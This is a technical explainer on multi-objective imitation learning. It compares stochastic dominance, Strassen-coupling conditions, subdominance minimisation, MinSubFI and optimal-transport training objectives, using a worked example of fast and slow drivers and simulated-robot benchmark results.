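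Even the feasible set may be impossible to learn from a fixed collection of recordings. If some streets appear in no recording, one of them could be a shortcut that makes the demonstrator's route suboptimal. Lazzati and colleagues therefore bound the feasible set with two others. The *sub-feasible set* contains the rewards that make the demonstrator optimal whatever the unrecorded streets are like, and the *super-feasible set* contains those that do so for at least one possibility. The super-feasible set is the cautious choice for a dominance guarantee because it can't leave out the reward of an optimal demonstrator, but the guarantee is harder to achieve because the set is larger.

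The feasible set depends on the demonstrator being optimal, and *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) observes that prevalent imitation methods assume at least near-optimality. Pooled demonstrations can break this assumption even if every driver is optimal. Suppose the town's only routes cost (2, 8), (8, 2) and (4, 4). The compromise has a lower average cost than the half-and-half mix of fast and slow trips under any weighting, so the pooled data has no feasible weights. If we calculate the feasible weights separately for each group, fast driving is optimal when the weight on time is at least 2/3, and slow driving when it is at most 1/3. Together, these ranges form a sensible reward class, over which the (4, 4) imitator fails. But calculating them separately requires knowing which group recorded each trip.

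The set of reward functions can also come from a user's ranking of sample outputs. Farajzadeh and colleagues (2026) use every reward function consistent with such a ranking, and define dominance as an expected reward that is no lower for any of these functions. The functions consistent with a ranking are the increasing functions of rank, so by the utility definition this condition amounts to first-order dominance in rank, even though it compares expected rewards as the older average-based guarantee does.

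Suppose a user ranks three outputs A, B and C from best to worst, and the current policy produces each a third of the time. A policy that always produces the compromise B does not stochastically dominate the current one, because with rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0 the expected reward drops from about 0.37 to 0.1. Moving probability from C to B does satisfy dominance. But if a second user has the opposite ranking, no change satisfies dominance for both users. Dominance requires each user's favourite to have a probability of at least a third and their least favourite at most a third, so all three probabilities must stay at a third.

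### A separate pairing for each weighting, or one for all

To compare two sorted lists, we pair the imitator's best trip with the best demonstration, the next best with the next best, and so on. Changing the weights can reorder the trips and so change the pairing. *Weight-by-weight dominance* lets each weighting have its own pairing, while *single-coupling dominance* requires one pairing that works for all weightings.

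A *coupling* is a way of pairing the members of two distributions, with fractions allowed, that uses up both exactly. If the imitator takes trip $i$ with probability $p_i$, and demonstration $j$ has probability $q_j$, a coupling is a table of non-negative numbers $\pi_{ij}$ with

$$\sum_j \pi_{ij}=p_i,\qquad \sum_i \pi_{ij}=q_j.$$

A coupling always exists because, as *Sawtooth models and asymptotic independence in large compositions* (2015) notes, drawing the two members independently gives one. With two equally likely trips on each side, independent draws put probability 1/4 in every cell of the table. Single-coupling dominance requires a coupling in which $\pi_{ij}$ is positive only if trip $i$ is no worse than demonstration $j$ on every cost feature. The even mix of (2, 7) and (7, 2) has such a coupling, which pairs (2, 7) with (2, 8) and (7, 2) with (8, 2), each with probability 1/2.

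Single-coupling dominance implies weight-by-weight dominance, since the imitator's trip in each pair is at least as good under any non-negative weights. The converse is false. Take an imitator that costs (2, 2) on half of its trips and (5, 5) on the other half. Its weighted costs are 2 and 5 whatever the weights. Let $m$ be the smaller of the two weights, which is at most 1/2. The demonstrations, sorted from best to worst, cost $2+6m$ and $8-6m$, and

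$$2\le 2+6m,\qquad 5\le 8-6m.$$

Both inequalities hold for every possible $m$, so the imitator dominates the demonstrations under every weighting. But (5, 5) is slower than (2, 8) and riskier than (8, 2), so half of the imitator's trips can't be paired with either demonstration. The weight-by-weight comparison avoids this problem because the pairing can change with the weights. It pairs (5, 5) with the slow demonstration when time has the larger weight, and with the fast one when risk has the larger weight.

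Davidov and Peddada use a similar example with three outcomes on each side to prove that the linear stochastic order is weaker than its single-coupling counterpart. They also find that the two orders coincide when both distributions have the same *copula*, meaning the same pattern of dependence between features. The drivers' example violates this condition because the faster trip is the riskier one in the demonstrations but the safer one for the imitator. The orders also coincide for multivariate normal distributions. With yes/no features, they coincide for up to three features but not for four or more.

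### Strassen's theorem

A theorem that Volker Strassen published in 1965 identifies exactly which reward functions a single coupling covers. Let $X$ be the cost features of a random imitator trip and $Y$ those of a random demonstration. There is a coupling in which $X\le Y$ on every feature with probability 1 if and only if

$$\mathbb E[u(X)]\;\ge\;\mathbb E[u(Y)]$$

for every bounded reward function $u$ that never increases when a cost increases. These functions include the weighted sums (over a bounded range of costs) and a great many others.

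The coupling implies the inequality because the imitator's trip has at least as high a reward in every pair. With finitely many trips, the converse follows from a fractional version of Hall's marriage theorem, a classic result about when a complete matching exists. If no suitable coupling exists, then some set of demonstrations has a larger total probability than all the imitator trips that match or beat at least one of them. We can then define a reward that is 1 for any trip that matches or beats a demonstration in this set and 0 for any other trip. This reward never increases with cost, and its expected value is higher for the demonstrations than for the imitator, so the inequality fails.

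For the imitator that mixes (2, 2) and (5, 5), the set consists of both demonstrations. The corresponding reward is in effect a bonus for any trip with a time cost of at most 2 or a risk cost of at most 2. The drivers earn it on every trip, but the imitator earns it only half the time.

Weight-by-weight dominance would ensure that the imitator averages at least as many speed bonuses and at least as many safety bonuses as the drivers, because each bonus depends on a single weighted sum. The imitator does match the drivers' average of one bonus per trip. It earns two on each (2, 2) trip and none on each (5, 5) trip, while the drivers earn one on every demonstrated trip. If each trip is capped at one bonus, the drivers still average 1, but the imitator's average drops to a half.

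Capping means taking the smaller of two test functions at each outcome, here the uncapped bonus and the constant 1. In *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, Yang and Yang (2026) prove that, for an order defined by a family of test functions, every ordered pair of distributions has an order-preserving coupling exactly when applying this operation to any two functions in the family gives another function in the family. Earlier mathematicians had shown that this condition guarantees the couplings. Yang and Yang add the converse, that without it some ordered pair has no such coupling.

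The choice between the two requirements depends on how well weighted sums describe people's rewards. If rewards are weighted sums, there is no reason to reject the mix of (2, 2) and (5, 5), since it is at least as good as the demonstrations at every threshold for every such person. But real preferences often include caps or joint conditions, such as a parcel having to arrive both quickly and gently enough, and requiring a single coupling covers those as well.

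A single coupling is also convenient to check. Without one, testing the full order means comparing probabilities over every *upper set*, a set that contains everything at least as large as any of its members. Davidov and Peddada count 18 of these for three yes/no features and 7,828,352 for six. Light notes that with finitely many outcomes, finding the coupling is a transportation problem, a standard optimization task. Farajzadeh and colleagues train their imitator by matching its trajectories with demonstrations. If each of the imitator's trajectories is at least as good as its matched demonstration on all features, dominance holds under every weighting. The (2, 2) and (5, 5) example shows that dominance is also possible without such a matching.

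The literature also uses the name "first-order stochastic dominance" for a different condition on several features, which *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) defines by comparing joint distribution functions. For cost features, the imitator must be no more likely than the demonstrators to be bad on all features at once, wherever one sets the cut-offs for "bad". This can permit a serious loss. Suppose that the demonstrations are an even mix of trips with time and risk costs of (2, 2) and (8, 8), and the imitator replaces them with an even mix of (2, 8) and (8, 2). The imitator passes because it is never bad on both features. Yet someone who weights time and risk equally has lost the trips with a cost of 2 and now gets a cost of 5 every time. With two objectives, Röpke and colleagues prove a guarantee for people who are *multivariate risk-averse*,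 which roughly means that they avoid whichever gamble contains the worst possible outcome, in this case (8, 8).

### Collapse, bad demonstrations and missing features

If a (2, 2) route exists, the imitator may take it on every trip. The route Pareto-dominates both demonstrations, so it can pair with either, and both kinds of dominance hold even though only one behaviour remains. Stochastic dominance therefore preserves distinct behaviours only when no single behaviour is good enough to replace them. A route that replaces both demonstrations must match the best demonstrated value of every feature, because someone who cares only about time requires a time cost of at most 2 on half of the trips, and someone who cares only about risk requires the same for risk. Counting an imitator's modes is therefore not a test of dominance, since an imitator with a single mode can pass and one with many modes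 can fail.

The imitator doesn't have to copy bad demonstrations. Suppose a third of the recorded trips have costs of (9, 9), a third (2, 8) and a third (8, 2). The imitator can reproduce the (2, 8) and (8, 2) trips and take the (4, 4) route for the remaining third, pairing (4, 4) with (9, 9). Bad demonstrations give the imitator more freedom, but they also lower the standard, because an imitator with costs of (9, 9) on a third of its trips also meets the requirement. Exceptionally good demonstrations raise the standard and leave less freedom. If one recorded trip in a hundred had costs of (1, 1) because the roads happened to be empty, the imitator has to do as well on at least one trip in a hundred, even if it never meets empty roads.

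As with matching averages, the guarantee doesn't extend to unmeasured features. Suppose the imitator achieves (2, 7) and (7, 2) by making more noise on every trip than the demonstrators ever did. It dominates them on time and risk, but once noise is included as a feature, none of its trips can be paired with any demonstration.

Adding features closes such gaps, but each one makes pairs harder to find. As a rough guide, suppose two trips come from the same distribution, with $k$ features that vary independently and continuously. The chance that one particular trip beats the other on every feature is $2^{-k}$, or 1 in 4 for two features and about 1 in 1,000 for ten. Copying the demonstrator's distribution exactly always satisfies the requirement, but few other distributions may satisfy it as features are added.

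### Near misses

First-order dominance does not distinguish a small failure from a large one. In the drivers' example, at least half of the imitator's trips must have a time cost of at most 2, and at least half a risk cost of at most 2. If no route offers both, every trip must meet one of these two limits. An imitator that takes the (4, 4) route once in a hundred trips therefore fails, as does one that takes it every time.

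Light found this problem in delivery records from the e-commerce company Olist. Light selected sellers with a much better record of fulfilling orders, then compared their later deliveries and customer reviews with those of another group. The selected sellers had a better average on every measure, but they failed first-order dominance because they did slightly worse in a small part of the distribution of one transit-time measure.

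Light's remedy is to tolerate some losses if large enough gains accompany them. Let $x_{ik}$ be cost feature $k$ of imitator trip $i$, let $y_{jk}$ be the same feature of demonstration $j$, and let $(z)_+$ stand for $z$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise. *Compensated stochastic dominance* holds with tolerance $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, if some coupling satisfies

$$\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\sum_k\beta_k\,(x_{ik}-y_{jk})_+\;\le\;\gamma\,\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\sum_k\beta_k\,(y_{jk}-x_{ik})_+.$$

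The left side measures how much worse the imitator's trips are than the trips they are paired with, and the right side measures how much better they are, with positive weights $\beta_k$ on the features. With both weights equal to 1, an imitator that always takes the (4, 4) route loses 2 on one feature and gains 4 on the other in every pair, so it needs a tolerance of 0.5. An imitator that takes that route once in a hundred trips and otherwise alternates between (2, 7) and (7, 2) has an average loss of 0.02 and an average gain of 1.03, so a tolerance of about 0.02 is enough.

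This gives a useful measure of how close an imitator has come, but a large tolerance brings back the original problem. At $\gamma=1$, the condition requires only that the weighted sum of the average costs be no higher than the demonstrators'. The weights $\beta_k$ also determine how much extra risk is acceptable for a given saving in time, which the two groups of drivers disagree about.

### When neither policy dominates

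Stochastic dominance is a *partial order*, meaning that for some pairs of distributions neither dominates the other. For example, with a weight of 0.9 on time, the (4, 4) imitator costs 4 on every trip, while the even mix of (2, 7) and (7, 2) costs 2.5 or 6.5 with equal probability. Neither dominates because the mix costs less than the (4, 4) imitator on some trips and more on others.

In a medical example from Röpke and colleagues, one treatment has an even chance of giving full effectiveness with no comfort or full comfort with no effectiveness, while another reliably gives 0.45 of each. A patient who values the product of the two gets 0 from the first treatment and about 0.2 from the second. But the first has better averages, at 0.5 each, and a patient who needs full effectiveness would choose it. Neither treatment dominates the other, so a training algorithm couldn't use dominance to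 choose between two such policies.

In *Beyond Expectations*, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2026) give this as one of two reasons why machine learning has made little use of stochastic dominance. The other is the lack of an efficient way to compute it. They generalise the concept so that it can compare any two random variables, and provide a procedure for finding the best option under the generalised definition. In experiments on supervised learning, reinforcement learning and investment portfolios, the method performed about as well as standard strategies that ignore risk and achieved better trade-offs against risk.

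This is a good answer to the practical problem, since an optimizer needs to know which of two candidates is better, but it doesn't resolve the underlying disagreement. A customer who needs a cost below 3 is better off with the even mix, while one who wants the best average is better off with the (4, 4) imitator. Any rule that compares every pair must either declare a tie or rank these two against one customer's preference.

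Imitation learning can partly avoid the problem because the demonstrations provide a fixed standard. A designer can require imitators to dominate the demonstrations, then choose among those that pass by another criterion, such as expected return. Early in training, though, there may be none that pass, and the training procedure still needs a way to compare how far they fall short.

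## How did earlier methods try to beat every demonstration?

One way to measure how far an imitator falls short comes from *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022). Its goal is a *uniformly superhuman* imitator, meaning one that is at least as good as every demonstration on every cost feature. People perform a task well on some occasions and badly on others, so a method that matches or beats their average lets the bad demonstrations lower its standard. Ziebart also worked on the pluralistic method of Farajzadeh and colleagues, but the 2022 paper is about skill and does not mention preserving variety.

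### One trajectory against all the demonstrations

As with the pairs in single-coupling dominance, a trajectory that is no worse than a demonstration on every cost feature has an equal or lower cost under any non-negative weights. This holds even if the weights differ between demonstrations, so it covers both a fast driver and a slow driver, or one driver whose priorities change with the weather. Ziebart and colleagues count ties as Pareto dominance, so an exact copy of a demonstration dominates it.

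Beating every demonstration is much harder than single-coupling dominance, where each of the imitator's trips only has to match its own partner. Against the fast drivers at (2, 8) and the slow ones at (8, 2), every trip would have to score at most (2, 2), and the town may have no such route. More data makes the problem worse, because the set of superhuman policies shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and can become empty, as the conference slides of Ziebart and colleagues show. If an imitator dominates a random demonstration 95 percent of the time, its chance of dominating all of 20 independent demonstrations is about 36 percent, and for 100 demonstrations it is below 1 percent.

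One way to relax the goal of beating every demonstration is to measure the *superhuman percentile*, the share of demonstrations that the imitator dominates, including ones it never saw in training. An imitator that always drives fast at (2, 8) has a superhuman percentile of 50 because it ties with the fast half of the demonstrations. One that always takes the (4, 4) route has a percentile of 0 because it is slower than the fast drivers and riskier than the slow ones.

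A count is a poor guide for training, though. Improving the (4, 4) route to (3, 4) leaves the percentile at 0, so a training algorithm would get no signal that the change helped.

### A penalty for falling short

*Subdominance* replaces the count with a penalty that shrinks as the imitator improves. For an imitator's trajectory $\tau$, a demonstration $\tilde\tau$ and a cost feature $k$, it is

$$\text{subdom}_k(\tau,\tilde\tau)=\big(\alpha_k\,(\phi_k(\tau)-\phi_k(\tilde\tau))+\beta_k\big)_+,$$

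where $(z)_+$ again means $z$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The *margin* $\beta_k$ makes the imitator beat the demonstration by some distance, which gives it a better chance against new demonstrations. The *slope* $\alpha_k$ sets how fast the penalty grows. The penalty reaches zero once the imitator leads by $\beta_k/\alpha_k$ units of the feature. To combine the features, Ziebart and colleagues either add up the penalties or take the largest.

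Take the (4, 4) route against the fast demonstration (2, 8), with all slopes and margins equal to 1:

$$\text{time: }(4-2+1)_+=3,\qquad \text{risk: }(4-8+1)_+=0.$$

The total and the maximum are both 3. The imitator's large lead on risk does not offset its loss on time. A relative version uses the percentage difference instead of the absolute one. The imitator's time is 100 percent above the demonstration's and its risk 50 percent below, so the penalties are 2 and 0.5. This version is useful when some tasks are much longer than others and would otherwise dominate the total.

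Ziebart and colleagues prove that, with the margins set to zero, the summed subdominance equals the imitator's largest possible excess cost over the demonstration when each weight can lie anywhere between 0 and $\alpha_k$. In the example, the worst weights are 1 on time and 0 on risk, for an excess of 2. Syed and Schapire's game also used worst-case weights, but it applied a single set to the average of the demonstrations. The (4, 4) route beats the average of (5, 5) under any weights, so it passes that test. Subdominance uses separate worst-case weights for each demonstration, and the same route then has an excess cost of 2 over each.

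### Which demonstrations matter

If the imitator already beats a demonstration by the full margin on every feature, that demonstration has zero subdominance, and small changes to it don't affect training. The demonstrations that do affect training are called *support demonstrations*, by analogy with support vectors in classification. A demonstration supports feature $k$ if its cost is no more than $\beta_k/\alpha_k$ above the imitator's.

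Ziebart and colleagues fix every margin at 1 and let training choose the slopes. For the (4, 4) route, the demonstrated time costs are 2 and 8, so the average time penalty is

$$\tfrac12(2\alpha+1)+\tfrac12(1-4\alpha)_+.$$

This falls until $\alpha=1/4$ and rises afterwards. At the minimum, the required lead is 4 units, which puts the slow demonstration exactly on the boundary. Adding a demonstration with costs (9, 9) would leave the best slope at 1/4, because the new demonstration lies beyond the boundary and has no penalty. The same would be true if its costs were (90, 90). Under feature matching, the added demonstration would raise the average from (5, 5) to about (6.3, 6.3) in the first case and (33.3, 33.3) in the second.

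This protection covers only demonstrations that are poor on every feature. A reckless trip at (2, 90) counts as much for the time feature as the ordinary fast trip at (2, 8). An abandoned trip is worse still, because a courier who gives up after five minutes records a time that no completed delivery can beat, and the failed trip becomes a support demonstration.

### Learning a cost function by subdominance

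The 2022 method is a form of *inverse optimal control*, a close relative of inverse reinforcement learning. It searches for weights $w$ whose cheapest trajectory $\tau^*(w)$ has a low average subdominance against the $N$ demonstrations:

$$\min_{w\ge0}\;\min_{\alpha\ge0}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \text{subdom}_\alpha(\tau^*(w),\tilde\tau_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\alpha\rVert^2.$$

The last term discourages steep slopes, and so favours wide margins when the imitator can dominate everything. The fixed margin of 1 prevents a trivial solution. Without it, setting all the slopes to zero would make the penalty vanish for any trajectory at all. Training repeats four steps:

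1. Compute the cheapest trajectory for the current weights.
2. Find the support demonstrations for each feature.
3. Raise a feature's slope for each support demonstration that the trajectory beats, and lower it for each one that beats the trajectory.
4. Raise the feature's weight for each support demonstration, by more if the slope is steep.

Only the ratios between weights affect which trajectory is optimal, so step 4 shifts emphasis towards the features that still need the most improvement. This shortcut assumes that raising a feature's weight will lower that feature's value. The paper also gives slower alternatives that estimate the effect of each weight.

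Ziebart and colleagues prove that subdominance agrees with the superhuman percentile in an ideal case, with unlimited data and the freedom to rescale each feature by any increasing function. The rescaling can give every dominated demonstration a penalty of 0 and every other one a penalty of 1, so the total penalty counts the demonstrations that are not dominated. With ordinary slopes, the two measures can disagree. If all slopes are 1, the (4, 4) route has a better average subdominance than always driving fast (3 versus 4.5) but a worse percentile (0 versus 50). An even mix of fast and slow trips also has an average subdominance of 4.5, because each trip is compared with both demonstrations.

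The method couldn't produce such a mix anyway, because for a given task it outputs only the trajectory with the lowest cost under one set of weights. When actions have random outcomes, the paper's appendix replaces each trajectory's features with a policy's average features, so it again compares averages.

*Superhuman Fairness* (2023) extends subdominance minimisation to classifiers, with measures of accuracy and fairness in the role of cost features.

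### How often the imitator should beat a new demonstration

The support demonstrations also give an estimate of performance on new data. Imagine removing one demonstration, retraining, and checking whether the new imitator dominates the one left out. If that demonstration wasn't a support, retraining changes nothing and the imitator still dominates it. Only support demonstrations can cause a failure, so for the version that takes the largest penalty,

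$$\text{superhuman percentile (as a fraction)}\;\ge\;1-\frac{\text{number of support demonstrations}}{N}.$$

With 50 demonstrations and 10 supports, the imitator should dominate at least 80 percent of new demonstrations. This bound holds on average over possible training sets, so a particular imitator can do worse. It also requires the demonstrations to be independent draws from one population. For the version that adds up the penalties, the guarantee applies to each feature separately, not to all of them at once. If all the demonstrations are supports, as both groups of drivers are for the (4, 4) route, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

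A second bound uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the subdominances. If $\mu$ is below 1, the percentile is at least

$$1-\frac1N-\frac{N^2-1}{N^2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{(1-\mu)^2}.$$

For 200 demonstrations with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, that comes to about 85 percent. The proof treats the subdominances as independent samples. The training demonstrations' subdominances aren't strictly independent, because the imitator was trained to make them small, so a figure calculated from training data is probably optimistic.

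The first bound also relies on the assumption that removing a non-support demonstration leaves the result unchanged. This can fail if the loss has several separate minima. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, a follow-up with some of the same authors, therefore assumes that the achievable feature combinations form a *convex* set, meaning that every combination on the straight line between two achievable ones is also achievable.

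Convexity doesn't seem to guarantee a single minimum when the penalties are added together. Suppose drivers can achieve everything on the line between (2, 8) and (8, 2), and anything worse. With the best slopes for each trip and no penalty on steepness, the average subdominance is 1.5 at either end of the line but 2 at its midpoint, (5, 5). The loss therefore has two separate minima, one for each group's way of driving. The published proof rules this out, so its guarantee is doubtful when demonstrators disagree.

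### The cursor experiment

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on moving a computer cursor to a target. Twenty people without motor impairments each performed 300 pointing tasks. The targets were circles with a radius of 10, 20 or 40 pixels, at least 200 pixels from the starting point. The computer recorded the cursor's position 100 times a second. The experimenters trained the method on 200 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. The six cost features were the summed squares of position, velocity and acceleration, each measured along the line to the target and at right angles to it.

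The comparison method was *maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning*. It assumes that the probability of a person producing a trajectory falls exponentially with the trajectory's cost, and fits the weights to the demonstrations under that assumption. For a fair comparison, its imitator also followed the lowest-cost trajectory under the learned weights. It dominated 50 percent of the test demonstrations, compared with 78 percent for the subdominance imitator.

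Ziebart and colleagues then tested whether cleaning the training data, by gradually removing the slowest demonstrations, would close the gap. The maximum entropy method improved, most sharply when the worst demonstrations were removed, but never got above 72 percent. The subdominance method slowly got worse, because the cleaning removed support demonstrations that resembled the test data. The maximum entropy method was ahead once 70 percent of the training demonstrations had been removed. When they cleaned the test data in the same way, the subdominance method stayed ahead at every level of cleaning.

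The subdominance method was also less sensitive to noise. Learning from a single task instead of 200 raised the cost of its trajectories by 1.03 percent on average, compared with 3.68 percent for the maximum entropy method.

This is good evidence about uneven skill because it comes from real people, while most earlier tests of this kind used computer-generated demonstrations. But the task unusually favours a superhuman imitator. A computed path can go straight to the target, so it beats any human hand on the three sideways features almost automatically. That leaves mostly a trade-off between arriving early and moving slowly. The 20 people also presumably all wanted to reach the target quickly, so the experiment didn't test how the imitator handles conflicting aims.

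### Demonstrations that are good enough

Inverse optimal control requires repeatedly computing the best trajectory, which is impractical for many tasks. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* removes this step and interprets demonstrations differently, using Herbert Simon's theory of *satisficing*. In this theory, people facing a hard decision settle for something acceptable instead of searching for the best option. For example, a novice who lands a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily may still be content with the landing.

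In the paper's formal version, a demonstrator has one or more *aspirations*, each consisting of weights $w$ and a threshold $\nu$. A trajectory is acceptable if $w\cdot\phi(\tau)<\nu$ for all of them. Aspirations can change with fatigue, experience or the weather, and the method doesn't learn them. It assumes that the demonstration was acceptable. Any trajectory that dominates the demonstration has an equal or lower $w\cdot\phi(\tau)$ for any non-negative weights, so it must be acceptable too. Zero subdominance therefore guarantees an acceptable trajectory, even if the demonstrator applies an increasing function to each feature before weighting it.

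People may also accept behaviour that doesn't dominate their demonstration. Suppose a driver who made a (2, 8) trip would have accepted any time cost below 5 and any risk cost below 9. The (4, 4) route would suit that driver, but we couldn't tell that from the demonstration alone. The share of demonstrations that an imitator dominates is therefore a lower limit on how often people would accept its behaviour.

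The training method, Minimally Subdominant Focused Imitation (MinSubFI), adjusts the policy directly, without a learned cost function in between. In each round, the program

1. runs the current policy on each task,
2. compares the resulting trajectories with that task's demonstrations and calculates the best slopes,
3. computes each trajectory's average subdominance, and
4. changes the policy so that actions from trajectories with low subdominance become more likely.

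Step 4 is a *policy gradient* update, a standard reinforcement learning method, with negative subdominance as the reward. An offline version uses the recorded demonstrations instead of new runs, giving more weight to those that the current policy is likely to produce. The experimenters used it to get a starting policy for the online version.

Unlike the 2022 method, MinSubFI trains a policy that can act randomly, so it could in principle represent several behaviours. But the loss is an average over the policy's trajectories, so for fixed slopes it gives no more incentive to keep a second behaviour than expected return does.

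### Learning from parts of a demonstration

A demonstration can be poor overall and still contain a good stretch. Suppose a driver covers the first leg with a time of 1 and a risk of 4, then gets lost and finishes the trip with totals of 10 and 13. An imitator that covers each of the two legs with a time of 2 and a risk of 4 has totals of 4 and 8. It beats the whole trip by enough that, with slopes and margins of 1, the demonstration has no influence. On the first leg alone, though, the imitator is slower, and its subdominance is 3, with 2 from time and 1 from the missing margin on risk.

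The *snippet* version of MinSubFI can learn from the good part of a bad demonstration without anyone labelling it. It picks a random moment in a demonstration, starts the imitator from the same situation, and compares short pieces of the two trajectories. It then trains on the pairs with the highest subdominance.

Comparing summed costs can favour a policy that fails early over one that succeeds slowly, as the paper's appendix illustrates. Suppose every step costs 10 until the task succeeds, and the demonstrator succeeds at a cost of 40. One imitator takes a longer route and succeeds at a cost of 60. Another fails early, at a cost of 30. The imitator that fails has the lower subdominance. In some tasks, policies that started from random behaviour learned to end the episode early. The remedy was to add a fixed cost for every missing step up to a chosen length.

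### Experiments on games and simulated robots

The experimenters used five standard simulations: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and moving three kinds of legged robot. For each, they recorded 100 demonstrations from a deliberately imperfect trained policy. The demonstrations varied widely in quality, with returns for the hopping robot ranging from 6 to 3,441.

The baselines included behavioural cloning, GAIL and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which is related to GAIL and recovers a reward function. The last baseline, T-REX, learns a reward function from ranked demonstrations.

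The first measure, *relative acceptability*, is the rate at which the imitator dominates demonstrations, divided by the rate at which a random demonstration dominates the others. A value of 1 means the imitator does as well as a typical demonstration. The second measure is the simulation's own return, which the imitators never received. For each task, the table compares online MinSubFI with the baseline that had the highest relative acceptability.

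| Task | Mean return of demonstrations | MinSubFI: acceptability | MinSubFI: return | Best baseline: acceptability | Best baseline: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 116 | 2.64 | 198 | GAIL, 2.24 | 200 |
| Spacecraft | 113 | 1.03 | 268 | AIRL, 0.02 | −416 |
| Hopper | 858 | 1.63 | 1,470 | GAIL, 6.40 | 601 |
| Half-cheetah | 686 | 1.93 | 1,591 | GAIL, 3.99 | 1,595 |
| Walker | 891 | 1.44 | 1,688 | Behavioural cloning, 8.73 | 526 |

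MinSubFI is more consistent than the baselines. Its acceptability is above 1 on every task, while each baseline's is at or near zero on at least one. But on each of the three robots, at least one baseline has a much higher acceptability. Online MinSubFI earned higher returns than the demonstrations on every task, though a version of T-REX that used the same cost features reached 2,657 on the hopper.

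High acceptability does not reliably indicate good performance. On the walker, behavioural cloning has the highest acceptability in the table but a lower return than the demonstrations. On the spacecraft, a variant of MinSubFI that learned its own cost features had the best acceptability of any method, 2.24, but an average return of −269. The trap described above may explain both results, since a run that ends in an early fall or crash accumulates little cost. Conversely, T-REX had an acceptability of only 0.04 even though it kept the pole upright almost perfectly. Its cart moved from side to side far more than the demonstrators' did.

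The experimenters also varied the quality of the demonstrations by keeping only the best or worst 60 to 90 percent. MinSubFI generally held up better than T-REX and AIRL as the demonstrations got worse, except on the half-cheetah, where T-REX did very well.

For the last test, non-experts landed the spacecraft with a game controller. Their average return was 173, and online MinSubFI reached 193. Every baseline and most of the other MinSubFI variants had negative averages, and the better of the two snippet versions reached only 6. The result is encouraging for online MinSubFI, but it comes from a single game and three training runs.

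### Neither paper measured variety

None of the several quality measures in either paper shows how many distinct behaviours an imitator has kept. The superhuman percentile can't distinguish an imitator that always drives fast from one that alternates between fast and slow. Both dominate half of the demonstrations, since each trip ties with the demonstrations driven at the same speed and loses to the others on some feature.

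Variety would have been hard to study with this data anyway. The synthetic demonstrations for each simulation came from a single policy, so they differed mainly in how well each run went. The human landings may have included different styles, but the paper reports only their returns.

*Value-Aligned Imitation via Focused Satisficing*, an earlier workshop version by Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2024), claims that if a system is much more capable than its demonstrators expect, a learned policy can sufficiently satisfy all of them, even when their objectives differ. This holds if the town has a (2, 2) route, but not if the best compromise is (4, 4).

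## How does optimal transport turn dominance into a training objective?

Subdominance compares every trajectory with every demonstration, so it penalises an imitator for driving fast in some trajectories and slowly in others, even if it does both better than the demonstrators. In *pluralistic stochastic dominance* (PSD), Farajzadeh and colleagues instead match the imitator's trajectories with demonstrations and define the training objective over the matched pairs. The matching comes from *optimal transport*, the problem of finding the coupling with the lowest total pairing cost.

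Several objectives fit that description. The one below is the simplest from general transport theory, and the published method may differ in its pairing cost and policy update.

### The cheapest pairing

As before, $p_i$ and $q_j$ are the probabilities of imitator trajectory $i$ and demonstration $j$, and $x_{ik}$ and $y_{jk}$ are their values on cost feature $k$. The cost of pairing them is the imitator's total shortfall:

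$$c_{ij}=\sum_k (x_{ik}-y_{jk})_+ .$$

This is subdominance with every slope set to 1 and every margin to 0. The transport problem is then

$$\min_{\pi}\;\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,c_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j\pi_{ij}=p_i,\quad \sum_i\pi_{ij}=q_j .$$

The total and the constraints are all linear in the unknown $\pi_{ij}$, so standard linear programming finds an exact solution.

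Take the imitator that drives an even mix of (2, 7) and (7, 2), against fast demonstrations at (2, 8) and slow ones at (8, 2). The four possible pairs cost:

| Imitator's trip | Demonstration (2, 8) | Demonstration (8, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 7) | 0 | 5 |
| (7, 2) | 5 | 0 |

The best coupling uses only the two zeros, so its total is 0, whereas averaging over all four pairs gives 2.5. The (4, 4) route gives 2 against either demonstration, so its total is 2 under any pairing. Averaging over all pairs therefore ranks the (4, 4) compromise first, while matching ranks the imitator that drives both ways first.

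| Imitator | Average over all pairs | Best coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix of (2, 7) and (7, 2) | 2.5 | 0 |
| Exact copy: even mix of (2, 8) and (8, 2) | 3 | 0 |
| Always (4, 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Always fast, at (2, 8) | 3 | 3 |
| Memoryless: half (5, 5), a quarter each (2, 8) and (8, 2) | 3 | 1.5 |

Averaging gives a score of 3 to an exact copy, to an imitator that always drives fast, and to the memoryless imitator that changes speed at the bridge. Matching gives them 0, 3 and 1.5, respectively.

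The matching matters only because the cost is one-sided. If gains could offset losses, each pair would cost $\sum_k(x_{ik}-y_{jk})$, and every coupling would have the same total: the imitator's average costs minus the demonstrators'. The objective would then only compare averages, which is the comparison PSD is meant to replace.

Both sets of constraints are needed. Without the requirement to use up the demonstrations, each trip could pair with whichever demonstration gave the lowest cost, and an imitator that always drove fast would have a total of 0. Without the requirement to use up the imitator's trips, each demonstration could pair with whichever trip gave the lowest cost, however rare that trip was. An imitator that drove (2, 7) on one trip in a hundred and (7, 2) on the rest would then also have a total of 0, although someone in a hurry would almost never get a fast trip. With both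 constraints, its total is 2.45, because 49 percent of its trips are slow and have to pair with fast demonstrations at a cost of 5.

### What a low total guarantees

No pair can have a negative cost, so a total of zero means that every pair the coupling uses has zero cost. In each of these pairs, the imitator's trip is no worse than its partner on any feature, which is the definition of single-coupling dominance. Conversely, any coupling with this property has a total cost of zero, the lowest possible. By Strassen's theorem, the guarantee then covers every reward function that never rises when a feature's cost rises.

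The objective is therefore as strict as single-coupling dominance. The even mix of (2, 2) and (5, 5) has a total of 1.5, because a (5, 5) trip has a penalty of 3 when matched with either demonstration. Training would push an imitator away from this mix, even though it dominates the demonstrations under every weighting.

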